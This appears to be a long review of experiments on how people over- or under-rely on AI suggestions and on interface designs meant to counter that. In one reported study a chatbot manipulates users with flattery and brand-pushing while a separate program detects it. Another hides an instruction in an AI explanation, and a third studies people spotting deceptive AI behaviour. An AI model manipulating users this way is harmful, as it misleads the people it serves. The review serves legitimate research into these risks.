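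### Extra work, bonuses and attitudes to AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured over-reliance and under-reliance directly by using a task with right answers. They asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's output but had chosen them to imitate real AI errors.

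The researchers varied three things at random:

- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- People who flagged an error either had to type the correct value or could simply move on.
- Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 in basic pay, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone then saw the same seven remaining suggestions, four wrong and three right. Accuracy was the share that a person judged correctly. Accepting all seven would have given 43%, and rejecting all seven 57%.

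People who had to do the extra work of typing a correct value flagged fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong ones but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% vs. 66%, p = 0.028), but this difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for people's characteristics.

Requiring people to type a value increased over-reliance without reducing accuracy. It may have kept some people from rejecting correct suggestions, because they realised the suggested figure was right when they couldn't find a better one. If the same error rates applied to an AI that is right 90% of the time, the requirement would help more.

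Whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong made no meaningful difference. This is encouraging, but people had to notice the early errors themselves, and anyone who accepted three wrong figures had little reason to become more suspicious.

The bonus did not improve accuracy. It may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best.

A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views were more accurate, accepting fewer wrong suggestions but rejecting more right ones. The association remained after Beck and colleagues accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. They call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance.

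Beck and colleagues recommend hiring a diverse group of annotators rather than only sceptics. Scepticism helps when four of every seven suggestions are wrong, but it could lower accuracy with an AI that is nearly always right.

How often people caught errors also depended on the type of error. They caught 82% of errors like swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. The researchers had no group without suggestions, so people may have missed some of these errors because they misunderstood the rules themselves. The researchers didn't use the answers to choose later tables, so this was a series of separate checks rather than a loop.

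### Correcting should not take more effort than accepting

If an interface fills in a rating of 4 and the user can accept it by clicking "Next" but has to open a menu to change it, a tired user will probably leave many ratings at 4. The optimizer treats these the same as ratings the user meant. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that even a little typing discourages corrections, although they don't show that requiring it lowers overall accuracy.

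Designers can make the effort more equal in several ways:

- **Leave the rating empty.** If the interface has to show a suggested score, it can appear next to an unfilled scale, so that any rating takes one click. The interface could also wait until the user has answered before showing it.
- **Separate flagging from fixing.** One person marks a label as right or wrong with a single click, and someone else finds the correct label. Beck and colleagues recommend this, but the total cost should include the second person's time.
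- **Make accepting take more work.** In the greenhouse gas task, the interface could ask everyone to click on the table cell that contains the right figure, whether or not they agree with the AI. This might preserve the apparent benefit of typing a value, which was fewer false alarms, without favouring the AI's answer.

These designs are still largely untested. The tag highlighting in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the effect of effort either, because a coloured tag also attracts attention.

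### Time savings, shared errors and agreement

Suggestions can still be worthwhile if they save enough time. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions made annotation faster and cheaper, but Schroeder and colleagues found no saving. Combining answers removes many errors when people label items alone, because they tend to make different mistakes, but people who see the same wrong suggestion tend to make the same mistake.

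Suppose a company needs to give each of 1,000 photos one of two labels. People working alone are right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. An AI is also right 85% of the time. People who see its suggestions reject 5% of the right ones and accept 70% of the wrong ones.

| | No suggestion | Suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| One person's label is right | 85% | 85% |
| Two people agree | 75% | 86% |
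| The majority of three people is right | 94% | 88% |

When people see the machine's suggested rating, they agree with each other more often, which makes the labels look more reliable. But individual accuracy is the same, and a majority vote is wrong about twice as often.

Now suppose a label takes 60 seconds without a suggestion and 40 seconds with one. The company asks two people to label each photo and a third only if they disagree. Suggestions save about 14 hours of work but add 63 wrong labels, or one error for every 13 minutes saved. That may be acceptable for a holiday album and unacceptable for medical images.

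A wrong majority label can also look certain. With these numbers, three people would all accept the same wrong suggestion 34% of the time. If the company treats unanimous answers as settled, nobody will check those photos again.

The same problem affects tests of the AI itself. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's tags against the annotators' majority labels using F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong and missed tags and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its tags. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way, though neither model had changed.

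Suggestions can also change the conclusions that people draw from the data. Without suggestions, "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motivation for getting vaccinated, with 4 of the 200 quotes. With GPT-4's listed tags, it rose to 19 quotes and tied for second most common.

Companies that use suggestions should therefore have people label a random sample of items without seeing the suggestions, and use only that sample to measure the AI's accuracy. In a rating loop, designers can similarly hide the suggested score in some randomly chosen rounds. If ratings are consistently closer to the optimizer's predictions when users can see those predictions, the display is probably influencing the ratings.

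## Require thought before a suggestion is accepted

A program that learns someone's taste in photos can hide its predicted scores, but one that helps people check labels, summaries or diagnoses usually has to show its suggestions, because they are the reason for using it. Designers can still add a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation, where people work through checklists, take "diagnostic time-outs" or come up with an alternative diagnosis before they accept the obvious one.

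Suppose an AI has read a contract and suggests 3 May as the signing date, which a reviewer has to confirm or correct. The table shows five versions of this step.

| Step | What the reviewer sees and does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The screen shows the contract and an empty date field. The reviewer enters a date, sees the suggestion, then keeps or changes the date. | The reviewer clings to a wrong first answer. |
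| Ask for the suggestion | The screen shows the contract, an empty field and a "Show suggestion" button. | The reviewer presses the button every time. |
| Wait | The screen shows the contract and the suggestion, but the "Accept" button stays grey for ten seconds. | The reviewer checks their phone. |
| Checklist | The "Accept" button works only after the reviewer ticks boxes such as "I found the signature page". | The reviewer ticks the boxes without looking. |
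| Say why it might be wrong | The reviewer sees the suggestion and has to type a reason to doubt it. | The reviewer types anything, or talks themselves out of a right answer. |

Answering first and having to request the suggestion both let the reviewer read the contract before seeing an anchor. With a checklist or a question, the reviewer has already seen 3 May and has to reconsider it. A wait can have either effect, depending on whether it comes before or after the suggestion.

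### The most effective steps were the least popular

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the 199-participant experiment that much of the later work builds on. It compared three forcing designs, one of which had people answer first, with two interfaces that simply explained the AI's suggestions and with no AI at all. People over-relied on the AI significantly less with the forcing designs than with the simple explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company choosing by satisfaction survey would have rejected the most effective designs.

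Reducing over-reliance doesn't guarantee better answers, because a forcing step could also make people reject correct suggestions more often, as interface B did in the earlier labelling example.

The benefit also depended on the person. Psychologists use "need for cognition" to describe how willing someone is to do demanding thinking that nobody requires. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats it as a stable personality trait and reports that people with a high need for cognition benefit more from cognitive forcing. These people may also be the ones who need it least. Buçinca and colleagues looked for this difference because a step that mainly helps people who already think carefully could widen the gap between users.

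### Answering first keeps an independent judgment

If people answer before they see the AI's suggestion, the tool can store a first answer that the suggestion for that item has not influenced. This answer is useful whether or not people then use the suggestion well. Evaluators can use it to measure the AI's accuracy, and a majority vote of several people's first answers avoids the shared errors that suggestions cause.

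It is less clear whether people's final answers improve. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues with 19 radiologists. Some saw the AI's finding together with the X-ray, while others gave a provisional diagnosis before seeing the finding. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often and found it less helpful, but they took no longer overall. Less agreement could mean that they caught more of the AI's errors, ignored more of its correct findings, or both.

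An experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes separates these possibilities better. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each. Participants answered each question alone, saw the AI's suggestion, then answered again. The table counts all 2,160 pairs of answers.

| First answer → second answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1,131 | 109 |
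| Right → wrong | 62 | 94 |
| Wrong → right | 200 | 19 |
| Wrong → wrong | 281 | 264 |

The researchers emphasise over-reliance, which was common. When the AI was wrong and people had started with the right answer, they gave it up in 94 of 203 cases (46%). But when the AI was right and people had started with a wrong answer, they stayed wrong in 281 of 481 cases (58%). Failing to use good advice led to about three times as many wrong answers as abandoning right answers for bad advice. Accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 67.5%, while the AI alone was right 77.5% of the time. Answering first didn't prevent either fault, but everyone answered first, so the figures can't show whether people would have done better or worse if they had seen the suggestion immediately.

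### People may cling to their first answer

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes people give up a first answer. The analysis covers 283 people who each read data about 15 university students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Most also saw an explanation.

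People's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%. Accepting every suggestion would have done about as well, because the AI was right on 11 of the 15 cases. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad, but not very well.

The longer people had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to switch. Spillner and colleagues say that doubling the time reduced the likelihood of switching by 18%, but that figure is a reduction in the odds. If the model used natural logarithms throughout, the 18% also applies to a 2.7-fold increase in time rather than a doubling. Doubling the time would then lower a switching rate of 43% to about 40%.

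People who thought for longer about their first choice were slightly harder to persuade, but this doesn't seem to reflect better judgment. First choices were right 65.4% of the time when people took less than two seconds and 64.6% when they took more than 20. This fits the researchers' explanation that people became attached to their choice. However, people decided for themselves how long to think, so some other difference between cases could explain the link.

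The researchers asked whether answering first might increase under-reliance as well as reduce over-reliance. They tested another 150 people who saw the suggestion immediately, but left them out of this analysis.

Answering first also does little to catch mistakes that the person and the AI share, because agreement reassures people. When the AI agreed with them, participants took about half as long to make their final choice and almost never changed their answer. In one easy case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation. Of the people shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

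### Let someone else settle disagreements

A tool doesn't have to ask the same person to reconsider. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, describe how the language-learning company Duolingo labelled short texts in 11 languages by what they reveal about the speaker. The sentence "My wife is smart", for example, suggests that the speaker is an adult. The researchers were worried about the effect that Schroeder and colleagues had found, in which suggested tags changed people's answers, so they organised the work in three steps:

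1. One trained annotator per language labelled the texts before anyone considered the model's labels.
2. A senior expert reviewed selected texts on which the annotator and a language model disagreed, along with a random sample of others.
3. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

This has several advantages over showing annotators the model's answer. Nobody has to back down from a first answer, the extra time goes to texts where an error is likely, and the expert may find errors that the annotator and the model share by checking the random sample. But the expert sees the model's labels and may anchor on them. The annotators' guidelines also drew on patterns that GPT-4o had found in earlier labels, so the model could still influence annotators indirectly. The design is sensible, but Gao and colleagues didn't compare it with another workflow, so they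 haven't shown that it improves labels.

### Pauses when trust is high

A pause takes time on every item, including those that people would have judged well anyway. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) therefore tested adding one only when people trusted the AI a lot. Participants answered 30 science questions with help from a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. For each question, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

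Trust and behaviour were closely linked in these experiments. When doctors in a similar setup had first given a different diagnosis from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

In the pause experiment, which used the science questions, people whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after they saw the AI's answer. Over-reliance fell and accuracy rose in these moments of high trust. The sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates also fell, so people weren't simply rejecting everything. When trust was below 5, the researchers showed the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer, hoping people would take it more seriously, but this didn't help much. Waiting seems to work better when people have something to think about,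 although the two pauses also targeted different levels of trust and different problems.

The experiment had about 30 people per group, and no group paused on every question. We therefore don't know whether the pause needed to come when trust was high or would have worked just as well at any time.

Knowing when to trigger the pause is also difficult. The researchers tried to infer trust from the AI's recent accuracy and similar signals, but no method had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting either high or low trust. A tool would have to keep asking people how much they trust it, which adds another interruption. When people rate outputs by taste, there is no right answer to reveal after each round, so trust may develop differently.

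### Reflective questions did not clearly help

In the third part of Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants answered each question once more with one of six kinds of support. One group of 18 people answered reflective questions that the AI generated about its suggestion. Another group entered how confident they were in their own answer. Accuracy didn't improve significantly with the reflective questions (p = 0.30) or the confidence ratings (p = 0.67), but it did when people could see the AI's confidence (p = 0.004).

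The results show no significant gain in accuracy from either questions or confidence ratings, and no significant gain in trust when people entered their confidence. This is weaker than the abstract's claim that both may have lowered accuracy and trust. With 18 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. Accuracy alone also can't show whether over-reliance or under-reliance changed.

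Ghosh and colleagues tested two more specific prompts on longer outputs. They asked 214 people to review AI-written plans for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article, together with the drafts that followed from the plans. Three of the five plans contained a seeded error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. Participants first judged how ready the plan and draft were. They then went through one of four conditions before judging again and giving written feedback:

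- With the assumptions prompt, they picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed.
- With the what-if prompt, they picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group did both.
- A control group just clicked "Proceed".

The assumptions prompt can direct attention to a real flaw. In a separate interview study, one participant didn't know where to start checking a plan. After the prompt, they noticed that the plan assumed access to information that the source didn't contain.

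The abstract says that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the results are less clear:

- **Over-reliance.** It was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, and only the difference between these two was significant. Neither differed significantly from the control group.
- **Under-reliance.** There were no significant differences. The control group had the highest rate, so there is at least no sign that the prompts made people needlessly suspicious.
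- **Accuracy.** The raw figures put the assumptions prompt first and the what-if prompt last. A statistical model that adjusts for people and tasks seems to show the reverse, with the assumptions prompt cutting the odds of accurate feedback by 55% compared with no prompt (p = 0.002).
- **Effort and opinion.** Overall workload didn't differ significantly. People rated the combination of both prompts as more helpful than either one alone, although it didn't produce significantly better feedback than no prompt.

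The contradiction over accuracy may come from a coding mistake. Compared with the raw figures, the model exactly reverses the order of the four groups and shows people doing better, rather than worse, on the plans with errors. Both reversals would make sense if the model predicted inaccurate feedback but the paper described it as accurate. In that case, the assumptions prompt did help. If not, the adjusted results contradict the paper's main conclusion.

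Another way to make people think is to show them only part of the explanation for a suggestion, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on this approach, one with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

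### Three steps that failed to reduce bias

Thinking harder about a suggestion helps only if people can find out what is wrong with it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Shrika Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies with advice from a biased AI. Three steps meant to force people to think failed to reduce the effect of the bias on their decisions, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. *AI Watchdog* reports only the results for bias, so we can't tell from it whether the steps changed overall accuracy, under-reliance or trust.

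One possible reason is that bias is hard to see in a single case. If an AI overstates the risk for one group of patients, each warning may look reasonable, and spending ten more seconds on the same file won't reveal the pattern. By contrast, a reviewer can catch a misread date by checking the contract.

Changing the suggestion itself may work better. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased. This experiment and the one by Vejandla and colleagues were separate, so they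 don't directly compare flags with forcing steps. But rewording a suggestion takes no extra time, so it is worth trying before adding a delay.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or pushing a particular brand. When a separate program detected such a tactic, some participants saw a warning from an animated dog. Others saw the warning and had to write a reply.

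People without any help followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. People given the plain warning followed 53.7%, significantly fewer. People given the warning and the written reply followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either other group. The reply may have added nothing or distracted people from the warning, but it is hard to tell with 30 people per group.

Self-reported awareness of manipulation didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a survey would have missed the benefit of the plain warning. People who trusted AI more at the end had followed slightly more of the manipulative advice (a correlation of 0.22). The analysis covered only decisions involving manipulative advice, so it can't show whether the warnings also made people reject good advice.

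### Professionals object to the time

Bach and colleagues interviewed eye doctors in Denmark, where 383 ophthalmologists were responsible for almost 700,000 patients in 2018. One hospital department uses an AI to mark signs of diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, on eye images. The researchers built a prototype that added three steps to this system: "hear the story first" (consider the case before someone else's verdict), "decision justification" and "consider the opposite".

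The six ophthalmologists who evaluated it accepted that anchoring was a danger, but they commonly objected that the steps would slow each examination. They disagreed about whether their diagnoses would improve, and some thought their accuracy couldn't get any better. Several thought the steps could keep them focused through a long day, and they expected more benefit in complicated cases.

These are predictions by six people and could be wrong. The study didn't measure time or errors. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment took no longer when they answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, probably because they had to look at the X-ray anyway. Typing a justification for every patient is more likely to add time.

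The eye doctors also had a reason to want a step like this. Their AI detects only diabetic retinopathy, so an image it leaves unmarked can still show glaucoma or a tumour. A doctor who examines the whole image before seeing the AI's marks is more likely to notice these than one who only checks the marks.

Steps that require thought may drive users away, and a tool can't collect ratings from people who have stopped using it. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in healthcare and law to tolerate such steps, but says that people usually abandon consumer products that demand mental effort. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the low ratings in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

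### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose interfaces A and B differ only in that B makes people wait ten seconds before they accept a suggestion. As before, A's users accept 95% of right suggestions and 70% of wrong ones, while B's users accept 85% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones. Of the AI's 100 suggested labels, 80 are right. Its confidence is fairly high for 70 suggestions, of which 63 are right, and low for the other 30, of which 17 are right.

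| Where the pause appears | Extra time | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (interface A) | None | 82 |
| On every suggestion (interface B) | 17 minutes | 80 |
| Only on the 30 unsure suggestions | 5 minutes | 84 |

Pausing only when the AI is unsure takes five minutes and removes two errors, whereas pausing on every suggestion wastes 17 minutes and adds two errors. This assumes that the AI's confidence is informative and that people respond to the pause in the same way on easy and hard items, so a designer should test both assumptions.

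If the AI were right only 60% of the time, pausing on every item would raise the number of correct labels from 69 to 75. Each additional correct label would take about three minutes, which is little time for a diagnosis but a lot for a photo tag.

A pause may be less worthwhile when a loop collects opinions. People took 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings in one of the experiments described earlier, so a ten-second pause would nearly halve the number of comparisons in a session. If the problem is inconsistency, the designer could use that time to collect a second rating of each output instead. Averaging two ratings with independent errors reduces the noise by 29%. A pause would have to reduce it by more than that to be the better choice, and none of the experiments here measured whether it does.

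When an interface suggests a score, the remedy that adds the least work is to have the user rate the output before seeing the suggestion, since the user has to rate it anyway. The system can use that rating and reveal its prediction at the end of the session, or never. If the rating and the prediction differ widely, the output can reappear a few rounds later with both numbers hidden, in case the user clicked the wrong score or missed something. The optimizer should then use both ratings, because keeping only the one closer to its prediction would let the prediction influence the data.

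A longer step makes the most sense before decisions that are hard to undo. A user who has rated 40 outputs might reasonably spend a minute looking for flaws in the final one, but spending ten seconds on each of the 40 would take almost seven minutes.

### Habit can wear the step down

People get used to interruptions, so they may start clicking through repeated pauses without thinking. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to security warnings as the warnings repeated, although varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles that language models play in decisions, mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors and notes that some studies found that forcing steps made automation bias worse.

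The experiments here provide little evidence about how quickly this happens. Ghosh and colleagues' participants reviewed only five plans. They often examined more steps than the assumptions prompt required, but they may not keep doing so through a working week. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants answered 30 questions, which is closer to the length of a rating loop, but they saw the pause only when their trust was high.

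The pause can become much less useful as people get used to it. In the example with an AI that is right 60% of the time, the pause adds six correct labels per hundred. If people stopped paying attention to it after the first 20 suggestions, it would add only about one, and the company would still pay for all 17 minutes.

These steps should stay effective longer if users see them rarely, which is another reason to save them for uncertain suggestions and final choices. Showing them between tasks may also help. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe brain-imaging research in which people ignored far fewer warnings when they appeared between tasks rather than during one. In a rating loop, that would be after the user finishes one round and before the next outputs appear.

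## Give users information with which they can check an output

Making a reviewer pause before accepting "3 May" as a contract's signing date helps only if the reviewer can check the date. A link to the signature page lets them check it in a few seconds, while an explanation that 3 May "fits the terms of the agreement" may sound reassuring but doesn't help them check. Information shown with an output reduces errors when it makes checking easier than redoing the work, and easy enough that people don't just accept the output.

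### When checking is worth the effort

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that over-reliance is partly a choice: people weigh the effort of checking a suggestion against what they gain from being right. Explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance in many earlier experiments, and Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, people still have to read the passage to check an explanation of a reading comprehension answer.

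A simplified calculation shows the idea. If checking always reveals a wrong suggestion, it is worthwhile when

cost of checking < chance that the suggestion is wrong × cost of accepting a wrong one.

If one suggested date in ten is wrong and each mistake costs a worker 50 cents, checking a date is worth up to 5 cents. For someone who values their time at $18 an hour, that is ten seconds, which is enough time to follow a link to the signature page but not to search a 40-page contract.

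Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their theory in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

| Study | What the researchers varied or measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difficulty of the maze | Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones |
| 2 and 3 | Effort needed to understand the explanation | Easier explanations reduced over-reliance more |
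| 4 | Pay for a right answer | Higher pay reduced over-reliance |
| 5 | How much money people thought an explanation was worth | People valued explanations more if they were easy to understand or the maze was hard |

The studies' sample sizes add up to 1,156, so some of the studies presumably share participants and are not fully independent. Mazes also suit the theory unusually well, because anyone can trace a path and see whether it reaches the exit. Explanations of factual claims rarely allow such a conclusive check. Pay may matter less in other tasks, since a bonus did not improve accuracy in Beck and colleagues' labelling experiment.

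### One summary, four displays

Suppose an AI summarises a city's 40-page transport report and writes, "Buses carried 4.2 million passengers in 2025, 12% more than in 2024." The report gives 4.2 million for 2025 and 3.9 million for 2024, an increase of about 8%. The 12% is the growth in tram passengers. A second AI checks the sentence and wrongly concludes that it is accurate. The table compares four ways of showing the result to a user.

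| Display | What the user sees | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Accurate" | Nothing, without searching the report |
| Verdict and confidence score | "Accurate (85%)" | Nothing about the buses |
| Verdict and explanation | "Accurate. The report describes strong growth in passenger numbers, including a rise of 12%." | Whether the explanation contradicts itself |
| Linked evidence | The bus passenger totals for both years, with a link to the page | The percentage, by dividing 0.3 by 3.9 |

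If the confidence score is reliable, about 15 in 100 verdicts with this score are wrong, but the user can't tell which ones. The score is more useful for deciding which sentences a person should check.

Evidence can mislead users too. If the AI had quoted only "a rise of 12%" from the paragraph about trams, a hurried user would see that the number matched the summary and move on. The quote should therefore include enough context to show what the number refers to. Supporting quotes also don't show what a summary leaves out, such as the closure of a third of the bus routes. To notice that omission, the user needs the report itself, or at least an outline of it.

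### Explanations and sources had different effects

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI suggested an answer to each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The second-to-last column shows people's final accuracy in the experiment. The last column shows what their accuracy would be with an AI that is right 80% of the time, if they accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers.

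| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Accuracy, AI right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more answers, right or wrong, while sources made them accept fewer wrong answers. They also conclude that sources helped people accept right answers, but they don't list that increase (from 67.2% to 73.4%) among their significant effects.

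With these rates, showing sources alone gives the highest accuracy if the AI is right less than 57% of the time. Above that, showing sources with an explanation does better.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked on a source, compared with 24% if they had sources but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people clicked more often. After clicking, participants still accepted most of the wrong answers. The links were real and mostly accurate, so worse sources would probably help less.

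People judged the quality of the explanations poorly. When answers had an explanation but no sources, participants rated how well an answer was justified at an average of 5.52 on a seven-point scale if it was right and 5.51 if it was wrong.

An explanation can still expose an error if it contradicts itself. One answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. However, only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest that an interface could highlight contradictions automatically,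 but they didn't test this.

### Evidence or a verdict for fact-checkers

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared similar displays in a task closer to repeated rating (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Each crowd worker judged whether dozens of sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate, although the ratings didn't determine which sentences came next.

An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people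 was right 71.3% of the time. So it makes sense to give people the sentences where the AI's confidence is low.

The researchers then tested nine kinds of help, with about 70 people for each. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences.

| Display | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
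| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Quotes without a verdict were the only display that helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. They were also the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3% (p = 0.023). Fuller displays helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without reasoning. Search results alone made no significant difference, probably because people still had to find the relevant passage.

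Combining the AI's confident verdicts with ratings from people who saw evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. Jain and colleagues credit the evidence for this improvement, but the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round, when the workers had less practice. In a later round, combining the AI's confident verdicts with ratings from people who saw no evidence gave 90.3% accuracy, so practice probably explains part of the gain.

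In that later round, unassisted workers were right 82.7% of the time over all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer improved accuracy on the uncertain ones (p = 0.65), and the full display with a verdict and a confidence score made people significantly less accurate (p = 0.004). A display that helps new raters may therefore be useless or harmful to experienced ones.

### Reasoning can persuade without informing

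Many chatbots now show some of the reasoning behind an answer. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether this helps people who have information the AI lacks. In the experiment, 752 participants predicted which of 40 job candidates a company would hire. For each candidate, they made an initial prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final prediction.

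For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI both had ratings of education and experience. For the last 20, people also had a rating of personality fit, which influenced hiring more than either of the others. The researchers told people that the AI didn't have this rating.

When people had the extra knowledge, they agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 81.3% if they saw a short version and 81.7% if they saw a long one. The reasoning couldn't help them judge whether personality fit should change the decision, because the AI had no information about personality fit.

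The effect on accuracy is less clear. Accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points from the first 20 candidates to the last 20 without reasoning, 16.2 with short reasoning and 15.0 with long reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning kept people from using what they knew. But they also report that reasoning made people slightly more accurate on the first 20 candidates, which left less room for improvement. People given reasoning could therefore improve less and still end up equally accurate, for example by going from 63% to 78% instead of from 60% to 78%.

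*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) examines how people judge AI answers to problems they can't easily check themselves. The study gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and rated their trust. The share of wrong answers they accepted can be calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

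| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. According to its introduction, reasoning and explanations increased false trust, but in its results the rate was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer. Explanations made people accept many more right answers and at most a few more wrong ones, so a smaller share of the accepted answers was wrong.

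Arguments for both sides look best because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, and the drop in acceptance of wrong answers, from 53% to 47%, amounts to about six answers. Jain and colleagues similarly showed fact-checkers one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't, but this made no significant difference.

Arguments for several possible answers may not help people spot the right one either. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting deceptive or unsafe AI behaviour. One kind of help listed up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. Another split the question into parts and filled in the answers the AI was confident about. The table shows how often a vote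 among three people was right.

| Help | All questions | Change when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers with arguments | 62.5% → 61.7% | +7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Question split into parts | 62.5% → 64.5% | +11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

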